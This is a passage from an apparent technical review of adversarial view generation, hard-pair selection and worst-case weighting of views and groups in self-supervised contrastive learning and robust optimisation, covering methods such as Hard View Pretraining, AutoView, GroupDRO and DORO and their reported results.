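All these adversaries need a limit because they can destroy the input. Robinson and colleagues leave the input unchanged and perturb the vectors that enter the loss. In their method, implicit feature modification, the adversary can move the positive's vector and each negative's vector by up to $\epsilon$, in whichever directions raise the InfoNCE loss most.

It does not need a network, because the gradient gives the answer directly. The most damaging change moves the positive straight away from the anchor and every negative straight towards it. For vectors of length 1, this lowers the similarity $s^{+}$ of the positive by $\epsilon$ and raises the similarity $s^{-}_k$ of each negative by $\epsilon$. Only the differences between similarities count in InfoNCE, so the modified loss simplifies to

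$$\mathcal{L}_{\epsilon} = -\log \frac{\exp\big((s^{+} - 2\epsilon)/\tau\big)}{\exp\big((s^{+} - 2\epsilon)/\tau\big) + \sum_{k} \exp\big(s^{-}_{k}/\tau\big)}$$

The positive's similarity to the anchor has to exceed the negatives' by an extra margin of $2\epsilon$. Robinson and colleagues train on the average of the loss with this margin and the ordinary loss, so that the encoder keeps its existing features while it learns new ones. The method adds no noticeable computation.

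In the horse example, the training signal $1-p$ was only about 0.01 for the encoder that uses only the watermark. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the modified loss raises the signal to 0.39, so the encoder keeps learning after it has found an easy cue. But the margin can be too large. At $\epsilon = 1$ it equals 2, the whole range of cosine similarity, and even a perfect encoder could at best make the positive and negative similarities equal after the margin is applied.

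However, the formula contains only similarities, so a margin produced by watermarks has the same effect on the loss as one produced by horses. As the number of negatives grows, the positive's own term in the denominator becomes negligible, and the modified loss differs from InfoNCE only by the constant $2\epsilon/\tau$, which does not affect training. Proposition 1 therefore still holds for the modified loss, and an encoder that suppresses the subject can still reach the minimum. Robinson and colleagues report that the method reduced feature suppression and improved performance on vision and medical imaging tasks. By this calculation, those improvements must depend on the limited number of negatives in a real batch.

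### When good augmentations already exist

The six methods date from 2020 to 2022, and several of their gains are over baselines that used weak augmentations or pretext tasks that developers no longer use. The next table lists the comparisons in which the ordinary encoder already had useful hand-designed views. "ADIOS" in the table is the version with a single mask per step.

| Adversary and setting | Without adversary | With adversary |
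|---|---|---|
| Viewmaker, with cropping and flipping only (CIFAR-10) | 73.2% | 83.1% |
| Viewmaker, with all of SimCLR's augmentations (CIFAR-10) | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| ADIOS, SimCLR (100 ImageNet classes) | 77.5% | 76.1% |
| ADIOS, SimSiam (100 ImageNet classes) | 76.4% | 77.2% |
| ADIOS, BYOL (100 ImageNet classes) | 74.3% | 80.8% |
| Lens, SimCLR (ImageNet) | 68.9% | lower at every price |

The adversaries added little to a full set of augmentations, with the partial exception of BYOL. The lens made SimCLR worse, and accuracy rose steadily towards the result without the lens as a heavier penalty limited its edits. The lens mostly learned to blur images and reduce their colour, which the augmentations Chen and colleagues designed by hand for SimCLR already do. When Minderer and colleagues switched off those two augmentations, the lens helped again, but not enough to match the full set.

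ImageNet accuracy shows only part of the lens's effect on SimCLR. On images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, the ordinary encoder's prediction matched the shape in 29% of cases, compared with over 40% for the encoder trained with the lens. When Minderer and colleagues fine-tuned both encoders on 19 varied tasks, the lens raised the average score from 48.8 to 51.5. Nearly all of this gain came from tasks about the structure of a scene, where the score rose from 33.8 to 40.2, while the score on natural photographs fell from 51.1 to 50.0. The lens thus seems to have reduced a reliance on texture that is harmless, or even useful, for classifying ordinary photographs. Adding the viewmaker to SimCLR's full set of augmentations similarly raised accuracy on corrupted images from 77.1% to 79.8%, with almost no change on clean ones.

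Later work looked for better ways to add learned views to hand-designed ones. *Constructive Assimilation* (2023) found that generated views improved classification on three datasets when an encoder used them alongside hand-designed views. How the two were combined mattered more than how the new views were made. *Multispectral Contrastive Learning with Viewmaker Networks* (2023) introduced Divmaker, a viewmaker variant that optimises for diverse views.

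It is harder to say whether an adversary would still help a current method. Shi and colleagues lacked the computing power to train on all of ImageNet, and their comparison with masked autoencoders covered only the masks. The pattern in the table suggests that an adversary would help only a little on ordinary photographs for a method such as DINOv2, whose augmentations developers have tuned for years. Adversaries look more promising for speech, sensor data and other inputs where good augmentations are less established.

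Current methods can still learn shortcuts, as LeJEPA apparently did from the noise in microscope images. But Patil and Wang countered that shortcut with a noise model, and Robson and colleagues countered the soundtrack shortcut with fixed single-modality views. Both groups knew what kind of shortcut to look for and could target it without an adversary, which might have hidden the subject instead.

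## Training comparisons: selecting and weighting views

An adversary that only selects or weights views doesn't alter them, so it cannot remove the subject of a photograph. However, it may favour views from which the encoder can learn nothing. How serious this risk is depends on the views the developer supplies and how freely the adversary can choose among them.

### Training on the hardest pair

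The simplest method of this kind needs no second network and learns no weights. Ferreira, Rapant and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Random Augmentations*, add one step to ordinary pretraining and call the result Hard View Pretraining. For each image, they make four random views instead of two, using the usual augmentations. The encoder processes all four, and the program computes the loss for each of the six possible pairs. It then updates the encoder on the pair with the highest loss and discards the others. With SimSiam, the chosen views $k$ and $l$ are those that maximise

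$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\cos(z_k, h_l) + \cos(z_l, h_k)\big]$$

where $h_k$ is the vector for view $k$ and $z_k$ is the output of a small extra network applied to that vector.

The hardest pair gets all the weight, as it would from an adversary with no penalty. But the weight cannot stay on one view for the rest of training, because the program draws new views at every step and chooses among only four.

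An example shows how much this limits the adversary. Suppose an encoder relies on a watermark that 5% of random crops miss. The watermark can't be used to match a pair if either crop lacks it, which happens in 9.8% of ordinary pairs. An adversary choosing from four crops can find such a pair whenever at least one of them lacks the watermark, or 18.5% of the time. With eight crops, the figure is 33.7%. Selection therefore roughly doubles or triples the share of pairs that discourage the shortcut. But it increases the share of useless crops in the same way. If 5% of crops showed only blank sky and these gave the highest loss, they would appear in 18.5% of the pairs selected from four crops.

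Ferreira and colleagues trained five combinations of method and network on ImageNet, three times each. The table gives linear probe accuracy and the training time relative to the ordinary method. iBOT combines DINO's method with masked prediction. The longer SimCLR runs lasted 200 epochs, and the published measurements do not include SimCLR's training time.

| Method and network | Ordinary, 100 epochs | Hard pairs, 100 epochs | Ordinary, 300 epochs | Hard pairs, 300 epochs | Relative time |
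|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, vision transformer | 73.5% | 74.7% | 75.5% | 76.6% | 2.21 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 71.9% | 72.9% | 75.3% | 75.7% | 2.01 |
| SimSiam, ResNet-50 | 68.2% | 69.0% | 70.4% | 70.9% | 1.64 |
| SimCLR, ResNet-50 | 63.4% | 65.3% | 65.5% | 67.3% | – |
| iBOT, vision transformer | 69.6% | 70.3% | 72.8% | 74.0% | 2.13 |

Hard pairs helped in all ten comparisons, by about one point on average. They also helped on other datasets and in object detection, where the gains were about half a point or less. A larger DINO network reached 78.8% after 400 epochs, compared with the originally reported 78.2%.

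These comparisons hold the number of training images fixed, but training with hard pairs takes up to 2.2 times as long. A developer could spend the extra time on more epochs instead. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of training length between 100 and 300 epochs, ordinary training for the same time would have gained about 1.4 points for DINO with a vision transformer, 2.1 for DINO with ResNet-50, 1.0 for SimSiam and 2.2 for iBOT, in each case more than hard pairs gained at 100 epochs. These estimates are rough, partly because the longer runs also used larger batches, but they suggest that hard pairs are a poor use of compute in short runs.

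Ferreira and colleagues measured the time saved by using hard pairs only on every second, third or fourth step. With DINO's vision transformer, using them on every fourth step cuts the slowdown factor from 2.21 to 1.34, but the researchers give no accuracy for these schedules. Halving the image resolution during selection removed the benefit.

### What makes a pair hard

Ferreira and colleagues recorded the augmentation settings and losses of 300,000 samples from SimSiam's training to find out what the program was selecting. The overlap between the two crops was the best single predictor of the loss, explaining 15% of its variance, while brightness explained 5%. The program selected the pair with the least overlap more than 40% of the time, compared with 17% by chance.

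This fits the InfoMin principle, since crops that overlap less share less irrelevant detail. But overlap only partly explains which pair is selected. A classifier given all the augmentation settings identified the selected pair at most 40% of the time, no better than always choosing the pair with the least overlap. Most of what makes a pair hard seems to depend on the image and the current state of the encoder.

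Ferreira and colleagues also tried replacing the selection with a fixed limit on overlap, which requires almost no extra computation. A limit that rose from 0.30 to 0.35 during training, close to the average overlap of the selected pairs, lowered accuracy by 0.8 points with SimSiam and 1.5 with DINO. A looser limit, from 0.4 to 0.6, raised accuracy by about half a point with SimSiam but lowered it with DINO.

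The worst result came from raising the overlap limit from 0.1 to 0.8 during training, which cut SimSiam's accuracy by 34 points, to about half its usual level. When the limit instead fell from 1.0 to 0.1, accuracy hardly changed. Pairs with almost no overlap were therefore very harmful at the start of training but harmless at the end, so whether a view is too hard depends partly on when it is used.

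Having more views to choose from did not help either. SimSiam's accuracy was 0.05 points lower with eight views per image than with four. Ferreira and colleagues take this as a sign that a stronger adversary makes the task too hard, but the difference is too small to show this. It does suggest that the extra views are not worth the extra computation. Better evidence comes from their attempt to train a network to choose the crops, using DINO on CIFAR-10. The network zoomed in until the views were a single colour. With a penalty on zooming, the best version reached 83.7% accuracy, compared with 86.1% for random crops. A version that could also rotate and stretch the crops reached only 31.7%.

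None of these experiments deliberately introduced a shortcut or tested for one. The higher accuracy is consistent with the encoder relying less on shortcuts, but harder views could also help in other ways, as they did when Minderer and colleagues replaced their lens with a simple adversarial attack.

### Learning how often to use each transformation

Ferreira and colleagues searched within a fixed distribution of views, whereas Tang, Li and colleagues (2022) change the distribution in *Learning Self-Regularized Adversarial Views for Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*. Their method, AutoView, starts from 12 image operations, such as blurring, inverting the colours and converting to greyscale. It applies up to two of them to each view and learns how often to use each one.

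If operation $o$ has probability $\pi_o$ and the encoder's loss on views made with it is $L_o$, the expected loss is $\sum_o \pi_o L_o$. The min-max objective over views has the same form, with weights in place of probabilities. Using an operation twice as often has the same average effect on the encoder as doubling its weight.

The adversary learns from the same forward and backward pass as the encoder. A gradient reversal layer flips the sign of the gradient before it reaches the probabilities, so the same update that lowers the encoder's loss raises the probability of high-loss operations. Learning the probabilities therefore adds almost no computation, whereas using hard pairs doubles the training time.

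To keep the adversary from choosing operations that destroy the image, Tang and colleagues add a self-regularising term:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{f_2} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[ H\big(f_1(v_1), f_2(v_2)\big) - H\big(f_1(v_1), f_1(x)\big) \Big]$$

Here $x$ is the original image, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are two views of it. The network $f_2$ is being trained, and $f_1$ is a slowly changing average of past versions of $f_2$, as in DINO. The cross-entropy $H$ is large when two outputs disagree. The adversary is rewarded for making the two views hard to match and penalized when $f_1$ gives a view a different output from the original image.

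The second term works a little like the reference loss in excess-loss weighting. If an operation destroys the image's content, both terms are high, so the adversary gains little. If it leaves the image recognisable but makes the pair harder to match, only the first term is high.

But the reference here is the encoder itself, so the term discourages the adversary from removing whatever features the encoder currently uses. If $f_1$ recognises images by a watermark, hiding the watermark changes its output, and the adversary is penalised for removing the shortcut just as it would be for removing the subject.

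Tang and colleagues trained DINO for 100 epochs on ImageNet and classified each test image by the labels of its nearest neighbours:

| Operations available | How often each operation occurs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard list from supervised training | Equally often | 59.7% |
| Standard list from supervised training | Learned probabilities | 63.5% |
| AutoView's list | Equally often | 69.3% |
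| AutoView's list | Learned probabilities | 69.9% |
| DINO's hand-designed augmentations | Set by hand | 69.1% |

The paper's headline gain of 10.2 points is the difference between the first row and the fourth. The new list, which leaves out geometric operations such as shearing and adds blur and greyscale, accounts for 9.6 of those points, and learning the probabilities adds the other 0.6. With the standard list, learning the probabilities adds 3.8 points, presumably because that list contains operations worth avoiding. This is still well under half the gain from choosing a better list by hand.

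When Tang and colleagues put geometric operations back into AutoView's list, the probability of using them fell during training and the probability of using greyscale rose. This is one of the few published records of how adversarial weights change during pretraining, and the weights moved in a sensible direction. However, the run included the self-regularising term, so it does not show how the weights would change with the adversary alone.

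Removing the term lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points in ordinary training, but from 70.5% to 66.8% in a faster schedule that starts with small images and enlarges them in stages. Hand-designed augmentations reached 69.2% on that schedule, so the adversary without the term performed worse than they did.

In 20-epoch runs on this schedule, the version without the term was only 0.3 points behind, but over 100 epochs the gap grew to 3.7 points. We would expect this if small, lasting differences in loss slowly made the probabilities diverge. Tang and colleagues did not publish the probabilities from the failed run, so this explanation is a guess.

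They also took the probabilities learned in one run and used them from the start of a new one. After 10 epochs, both runs scored 42.7%. This supports learning the probabilities once and reusing them, though the test covered only a short run.

In longer training, AutoView's advantage over hand-designed augmentations was small. For DINO with a vision transformer, it was 0.4 points on a linear probe at both 300 and 800 epochs. Extending ordinary DINO training from 300 to 800 epochs took 2.7 times the compute and raised probe accuracy by 0.9 points, from 76.1% to 77.0%. Using hard pairs at 300 epochs took 2.2 times the compute and raised accuracy by 1.1 points. Hard pairs may therefore be a better use of extra compute once longer training yields little improvement.

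### Weighting text, speech and printed text

Kulshreshtha and colleagues come closest to the weighting formula from the theory, because they minimise the tilted loss over a fixed set of three views. Each question appears as text, as synthetic speech and as an image of the printed words. But they fine-tune a language model with supervision, and the target for every view is the correct answer. The model cannot satisfy the objective just by matching one view to another, so the results provide little direct evidence about shortcuts in pretraining.

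Their main model was Qwen3-Omni, a language model that also accepts sound and images. They compared training on text alone, on the three views with equal weights, and on the three views with *adaptive* weights, which favour the view with the highest loss. All the tests in the table use text. Recall is the score on reworded questions about fictitious authors. In the editing task, the model learns to replace one fact with another, and generality measures whether it gives the new answer to a reworded question. All scores are out of 100, with standard deviations over three runs.

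| Measure | Text only | Equal weights | Adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-answering recall | 42.3 ± 0.6 | 50.7 ± 0.7 | 57.5 ± 0.7 |
| Forget quality | 13.8 ± 4.2 | 27.1 ± 9.5 | 54.5 ± 20.2 |
| Knowledge kept after forgetting | 61.5 ± 1.3 | 65.9 ± 0.4 | 64.8 ± 0.5 |
| Editing: new answer to the original question | 95.2 ± 0.5 | 99.7 ± 0.0 | 99.7 ± 0.0 |
| Editing generality | 61.8 ± 0.1 | 87.2 ± 0.8 | 87.0 ± 2.0 |

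Adding the views accounted for all the improvement in editing generality and slightly more than half of the improvement in recall. Adaptive weights added another 6.8 points of recall. They also raised recall by 2.6 to 6.9 points when Kulshreshtha and colleagues combined the method with each of three kinds of text augmentation. In all four settings, adaptive weights slightly lowered the score for knowledge kept after forgetting.

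Forget quality is much harder to interpret. It is the p-value of a test that compares the model with one that never saw the forgotten facts, so a small change in the model's behaviour can change it a lot. Adaptive weights doubled forget quality on average, but with a standard deviation of 20 points. When the training data also included paraphrases, adaptive weights lowered it from 14.2 to 8.8.

The weighting temperature fell from 1.0 to 0.1 during training. If one view's loss exceeds another's by 0.3, its weight is 1.35 times the other's at the start and 20 times the other's at the end. Kulshreshtha and colleagues did not test other temperatures, so it is unclear whether the falling schedule matters. They also trained each method until an early-stopping rule applied, so the number of updates could differ between methods. This may account for some of the difference between equal and adaptive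 weights.

They do not report the weights, but they do report the average disagreement between the three views' predictions (a KL divergence), which fell from 0.245 to 0.001 during question-answering training with adaptive weights. Predictions that similar must have had similar losses, so the weights were probably close to equal by the end despite the low temperature. In the forgetting task, disagreement grew, which makes weight collapse more plausible there. Results also varied most between runs in that task.

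Their theory explains why more views help. It splits the gradient for each view into a part that comes from the fact itself, which all views share, and a part that comes from the wording or modality. Let $G$ be the matrix of dot products between the view-specific parts, and let $\rho$ be the fraction of the text-specific part that survives rewording. The share of the improvement that carries over to a reworded question is

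$$\nu = 1 - \frac{1-\rho}{1+\Pi}, \qquad \Pi = \mathbf{1}^{\top} G^{-1} \mathbf{1}$$

Suppose the shared part and each view-specific part have length 1, all the parts are perpendicular to one another, and none of the text-specific part survives. Training on text alone gives $\Pi = 1$, so half of the improvement carries over. Training on three views gives $\Pi = 3$, so three quarters carries over. One change along the shared part helps every view, whereas relying on view-specific cues would take a separate change for each.

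The same theory does not explain why adaptive weights beat equal ones. In its linear model, any positive weights lead to the same final update if training raises the score of the correct answer by the same amount on each view. Weights could matter by changing those amounts. If training on hard views continues until they catch up with text, more of the update goes to the shared part. This could reasonably explain the gain in recall, but the experiments do not isolate this effect.

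### Weighting whole objects

*HOLA* (Aharonov, Shrout and Tal, 2026) also favours hard examples but caps the weights. It trains an encoder for point clouds, which describe a three-dimensional object by points on its surface. The encoder learns to match each point cloud with several pictures and descriptions of the same object, which CLIP-style encoders turn into vectors.

Aharonov and colleagues found that simply adding more matching views to a contrastive loss made their encoder slightly worse. Accuracy on Objaverse-LVIS, a test with 1,156 categories, fell from 13.8% with one view of each kind to 13.3% with twelve. This happens because the positives and negatives share the same total probability, and the force pushing the negatives away is proportional to their share. If one positive contributes as much to the denominator as all the negatives together, the negatives get half the probability.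 With eight such positives, they get a ninth. Aharonov and colleagues therefore remove the positives from the denominator, which raised accuracy with eight views from 13.4% to 16.5%.

They then weight each object by how poorly its vector matches its views. If every object has the same number of views, the weight of object $i$ in a batch $B$ is

$$w_i = 2 - \frac{\exp(\bar{s}_i/\sigma)}{\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{l \in B} \exp(\bar{s}_l/\sigma)}$$

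where $\bar{s}_i$ is the average similarity between the object and its matching views, and $\sigma = 0.5$. If half the objects have an average similarity of 0.3 and the other half 0.7, the hard ones get a weight of 1.38 and the easy ones 0.62. The average weight is always 1, and no weight can reach 2. A hopeless object therefore never counts twice as much as the average one, whereas under the min-max objective it could take all the weight.

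The weights raised accuracy from 16.9% to 17.7% on Objaverse-LVIS, from 55.4% to 55.9% on scans of real objects, and from 73.6% to 74.2% on a set of computer models. These gains are small compared with the 3.1 points from changing the denominator. They are only loosely relevant to weighting views, because all pictures of one object count equally. An object with a misleading description looks like a hard object, so it gets more weight.

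### When a high loss means a bad view

*SEM*, a 2023 contrastive method for multi-view data, does the opposite and gives less weight to pairs whose views are inconsistent. This makes sense when some views are unreliable. If one of several sensors is broken, its readings won't match the others, and a method that gives more weight to high-loss pairs would train mostly on its data.

Either assumption can be badly wrong. When Ferreira and colleagues chose the *easiest* of the six pairs, the encoder collapsed to 0.1% accuracy, which is chance level for ImageNet's thousand classes. Two nearly identical crops are consistent, but an encoder can learn almost nothing from matching them.

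A single loss value cannot settle which assumption is right, but a developer can train on the doubtful view for a while and see what changes:

| Measurement after extra training on the view | Hard but useful | Unreliable | Solved by another shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its loss on new inputs | Falls | Barely falls | Falls |
| Accuracy on the later task | Rises | Stays the same or falls | Stays the same or falls |

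The loss has to be measured on new inputs because a large network can memorise noise in the training set. If that loss falls, the view is not pure noise, but telling a useful feature from another shortcut takes some knowledge of the later task. Crops that disrupted SimSiam early in training did no harm later, so a view that looks unreliable in the first few epochs may only be too hard at that stage.

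By these standards, favouring hard views was reasonable in the experiments where it worked. Ferreira and colleagues took crops from ordinary photographs, and probe accuracy rose. Few of those crops were probably useless. Kulshreshtha and colleagues generated all three views from the same text. All three were evidently learnable, because the trained model gave the edited answer more than 99% of the time whether the question came as text, speech or an image.

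Sometimes a developer can check a view's reliability without using the training loss. When Kulshreshtha and colleagues extended their method to four models that accept only text, they first trained small networks to pass speech and images to the models. They then had each model transcribe what it received. On average, the models got 3.7% of characters wrong from images and 10.6% from speech. Part of a high loss on speech may therefore come from garbled names, which extra weight would not fix. They did not use these error rates to set the weights. Recall still rose on all four models, by 17.8 points on average, but they compared adaptive weights only with text-only training, so the gain may come entirely from the additional views.

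Aharonov and colleagues knew in advance which of their views were unreliable, because some of their descriptions were captions of similar-looking photographs from the web, which may show a different object. Instead of giving these captions less weight, they trained a small network to bring the captions' vectors closer to those of the object's own pictures. This raised accuracy on scans of real objects from 51.9% to 55.9%, eight times the gain from weighting hard objects. When a view is known to come from an unreliable source, correcting it may be better than either policy.

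### The missing test

None of these studies pretrains an encoder without labels on a fixed set of views, weights those views by the min-max objective and reports the weights. Ferreira and colleagues draw new views at each step. Tang and colleagues publish probabilities, but for image operations and with a term that restrains the adversary. Kulshreshtha and colleagues weight fixed views adaptively, but they use labels and do not report the weights. Aharonov and colleagues weight objects instead of views.

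These experiments therefore don't directly test several claims from the theory. One is that the weight settles on the noisiest view when nothing restrains the adversary. AutoView's poor result without its self-regularising term fits this claim but does not establish it. Another is that weights can move an encoder off a shortcut that is missing from only a few views. The experiments also provide no evidence that subtracting a reference loss would keep the weight on useful views in pretraining.

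A fairly small experiment could test all three. A developer could plant a watermark in most kinds of view, leave it out of one and corrupt another beyond recognition, then record the weights throughout training with and without a reference loss. A linear probe for the subject would show whether the encoder had learned anything from the view without the watermark. The video encoder of Robson and colleagues would allow a more natural test, because its sound-only and image-only views already lack the shortcut that the joint views share. They weighted all views equally, so it would be easy to see whether an adversary does better than equal weighting or puts all its weight on whichever modality is harder to match.

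## Evidence from weighting groups and domains of data

Researchers have tested worst-case weights much more thoroughly on groups of examples than on views. In most of these studies, the model is a classifier, and a group, such as water birds photographed on land, combines a label with an irrelevant attribute. A high loss on a group therefore means the model is failing at its actual task. A method that works on groups may still fail on views, because a high loss on a view means only that the encoder is failing at the pretext task.

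### Strong regularisation and early stopping

Sagawa and colleagues' method, GroupDRO, trains a classifier on groups whose weights grow exponentially with their losses. They tested it on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. In MultiNLI, the model has to decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" often accompany contradictions, so a model can use them as a shortcut. Some groups are tiny, such as the 56 of 4,795 Waterbirds training images that show water birds on land.

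The table gives worst-group test accuracy for pretrained networks that they fine-tuned on each task.

| Training | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, GroupDRO | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, GroupDRO | MultiNLI, ordinary | MultiNLI, GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, to convergence | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% | – | – |
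| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Under the usual settings, both methods fitted at least 99% of the training examples in every group. The loss was close to zero everywhere, so there was little left to reweight. The models did badly on the worst group because they did not generalize from its few training examples. This explains the results on CelebA and MultiNLI, but not the 17-point gain on Waterbirds.

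The strong penalty was 10,000 times the usual one on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA, which kept the network from fitting every training example. Under this penalty, ordinary training fitted the small groups poorly, and its worst-group accuracy on the Waterbirds *training* images fell to 35.7%, compared with 97.5% for GroupDRO. Regularisation alone therefore lowered worst-group accuracy, and it helped only in combination with the weights. On MultiNLI, a stronger penalty did not help.

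Sampling every group with equal frequency produced a good part of the gain on Waterbirds and CelebA without an adversary. In a wider search over settings, it raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 88.0% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for GroupDRO. On MultiNLI, however, equal sampling lowered worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 64.8%, while GroupDRO raised it to 77.7%. A test of adversarial view weights should therefore include equal weights as a baseline. In self-supervised pretraining, Hamidieh and colleagues found that resampling the groups did not consistently improve the representations.

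In view weighting, each kind of view, such as sound-only views, takes the place of a group. Each input usually supplies every kind of view, so no kind is rare in the way that water birds on land are. Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ examples, because small groups are easier to overfit, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%. If all views come from the same inputs, this term is the same for every view and does not change the weights, so it could matter only if some inputs lack a modality.

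Memorisation is also less of a danger when the program draws new crops at every step than when it trains on a fixed collection, such as recordings that each have one soundtrack. With a fixed collection, an encoder could memorise which sounds and images belong together. The training loss would then fall, and the adversary would move its weight elsewhere.

### When the weights make no difference

The effect of the weights also vanishes in methods other than GroupDRO. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) studied every method that gives each training example a weight, which may change from step to step, and trains on the weighted loss. ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary training on the average loss.

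Their argument is simplest for a linear model with more parameters than training examples and a squared loss. With weights $q_i^{(t)}$ and learning rate $\eta$, a training step is

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \sum_i q_i^{(t)}\, x_i \big(\theta^{(t)\top} x_i - y_i\big)$$

Each step adds a combination of the training inputs $x_i$ to the parameters, and the weights affect only the proportions. The total change is therefore also a combination of the inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such change makes the model fit all the labels $y_i$. Any method that brings the training loss to zero must produce that change, whatever weights it uses. Zhai and colleagues illustrated this with six images of handwritten digits, on which ordinary training, fixed weights and GroupDRO all converged to the same parameters.

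The loss provably reaches zero if every weight settles at a positive value and the learning rate is small. Under similar conditions, the result extends to very wide neural networks, where the difference in predictions shrinks towards zero as the width grows. A linear classifier with the logistic loss has no finite solution, but its parameters converge in direction to the same classifier under any such weights.

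Regularisation can change the outcome only if it is strong enough to raise the training loss. In a very wide network with the squared loss, if the regularised model's training loss stays below $\epsilon$, its predictions differ from those of the model trained without regularisation by order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. This agrees with the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, in which the weights began to matter once the network could no longer fit all the training data.

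The theory does not cover early stopping, though Zhai and colleagues cite benchmark studies in which reweighting rarely beat ordinary training on real data, even with early stopping. They also acknowledge that very wide networks may not represent ordinary ones. In their analysis, a wide network behaves almost like a linear model on fixed features, which is a serious limitation for pretraining because its purpose is to learn features.

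The proof does not apply to contrastive pretraining because it requires labels that fix the correct output for every input, whereas InfoNCE fixes only how outputs relate to one another. In the model of Robinson and colleagues, an encoder that represents only the watermark and one that represents only the subject both minimize the loss, so view weights could still affect which one training finds. The proof also does not apply when a view is too noisy for its loss to reach zero, or when the weights collapse completely, since it requires positive weights.

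Still, the result is a reason to expect reweighting to help less when one encoder can do well on every view at once. In the linear model, the final parameters depend on the training inputs and the starting point, so new inputs can change the outcome even though reweighting cannot. In the video experiments of Robson and colleagues, single-modality views greatly improved the encoder without any adversary, which is consistent with this.

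### An adversary that has to find a pattern

GroupDRO requires a group label for each training example. In adversarially reweighted learning, a second network sets the weights without these labels. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues designed the method for cases where a developer may not collect people's race or sex but wants a classifier that works for everyone (*Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, 2020).

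The adversary $f_\phi$ receives an example's features and label and outputs a number between 0 and 1. With $n$ examples, the weight of example $i$ is

$$\lambda_i = 1 + n\,\frac{f_\phi(x_i, y_i)}{\sum_j f_\phi(x_j, y_j)}$$

The second term averages 1, so the average weight is 2 and every example gets at least half of that. Dividing by $2n$ makes the weights sum to one, with a minimum of $1/(2n)$, so half of the training signal always comes from the plain average. This is the floor described earlier with $c = 0.5$, and it is hundreds of times larger than the floor in *DoReMi*.

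Lahoti and colleagues also restrict the functions the adversary can learn. On their small datasets, a linear adversary worked best. It can raise the weights across a region of the data, such as positive examples with low values of some feature, but it cannot pick out mislabelled examples scattered at random. The comparison method (DRO in the table) weights examples by their losses alone and has no such restriction. The figures are the AUC for the worst group, averaged over ten runs.

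| Dataset | Ordinary training | DRO, tuned for overall AUC | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| LSAC (law school admission) | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

Training with the adversary worked better than DRO on all three datasets. It also beat ordinary training by about a point on Adult and LSAC, but not on COMPAS. Lahoti and colleagues suggest that COMPAS is difficult because its labels are noisy and its groups are hard to identify from the other features. A linear model predicted race with 61% accuracy on COMPAS, compared with 90% on Adult and 94% on LSAC. These percentages are hard to compare because always guessing the largest group is more accurate on some datasets than on others.

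When Lahoti and colleagues flipped labels in the Adult data, both methods got worse. The two performed nearly equally until about 20% of labels were wrong, and beyond that DRO dropped much further. This threshold matches the smallest group they had set DRO to protect, which was 20% of the data.

For views, a similar adversary could receive the augmentation settings and learn, for example, to favour crops that overlap little. It could not single out an occasional corrupted crop. But in view weighting, noise often affects a whole kind of view, such as every recording from a broken microphone. Even a linear adversary can easily find that pattern, so keeping the adversary simple protects only against scattered errors. The floor would still help with a noisy view, because it keeps the other views in training.

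### Outliers attract the weight

*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) studied how worst-case weighting behaves on bad data. It used two forms of DRO that do not need group labels. CVaR trains on the average loss of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of examples, which amounts to capping each example's weight. $\chi^2$-DRO limits how far the weights can move from equality.

Outliers easily dominate such a method. If 1% of the examples are mislabeled and have the highest losses, they make up 10% of the worst tenth.

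On COMPAS, both forms of DRO were less accurate than ordinary training, and their accuracy fluctuated sharply between epochs. Zhai and colleagues then trained an ordinary model, removed the 200 training examples with the highest losses, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 of 5,049. On the remaining data, DRO became accurate and stable. This alone is weak evidence that outliers caused the problem, because the procedure also removes examples that are correct but hard. They got better evidence by flipping 20% of the remaining labels, which slightly hurt ordinary training but badly hurt both forms of DRO.

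Their remedy, DORO, sorts the examples in each batch by loss, sets aside the fraction $\epsilon$ with the highest losses and applies DRO to the rest. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and a batch of 100, it ignores the one example with the highest loss. The table gives worst-group accuracy. CivilComments is a set of online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not.

| Dataset | Ordinary | CVaR | CVaR with filter | $\chi^2$-DRO | $\chi^2$-DRO with filter |
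|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% | 67.3% | 69.2% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% | 65.6% | 67.2% |

The filter helped in all six comparisons, although the 95% confidence intervals overlap in three of them. It also made training steadier. On CelebA, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy between epochs fell from 21.5 to 16.8 points for CVaR and from 19.1 to 13.0 for $\chi^2$-DRO, but it was still higher than the 8.6 points for ordinary training.

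Later work supports DORO's diagnosis, that DRO overemphasises outliers, more than it supports DORO's algorithm. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds a similar filter to a smoother form of DRO because it also tends to overemphasise outliers, even though it does not directly optimise the worst case. This suggests that a KL penalty on view weights would reduce the outlier problem without removing it. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) argues that, because DORO's filter is a heuristic, the algorithm is not guaranteed to converge and can fail even at estimating an average from contaminated data.

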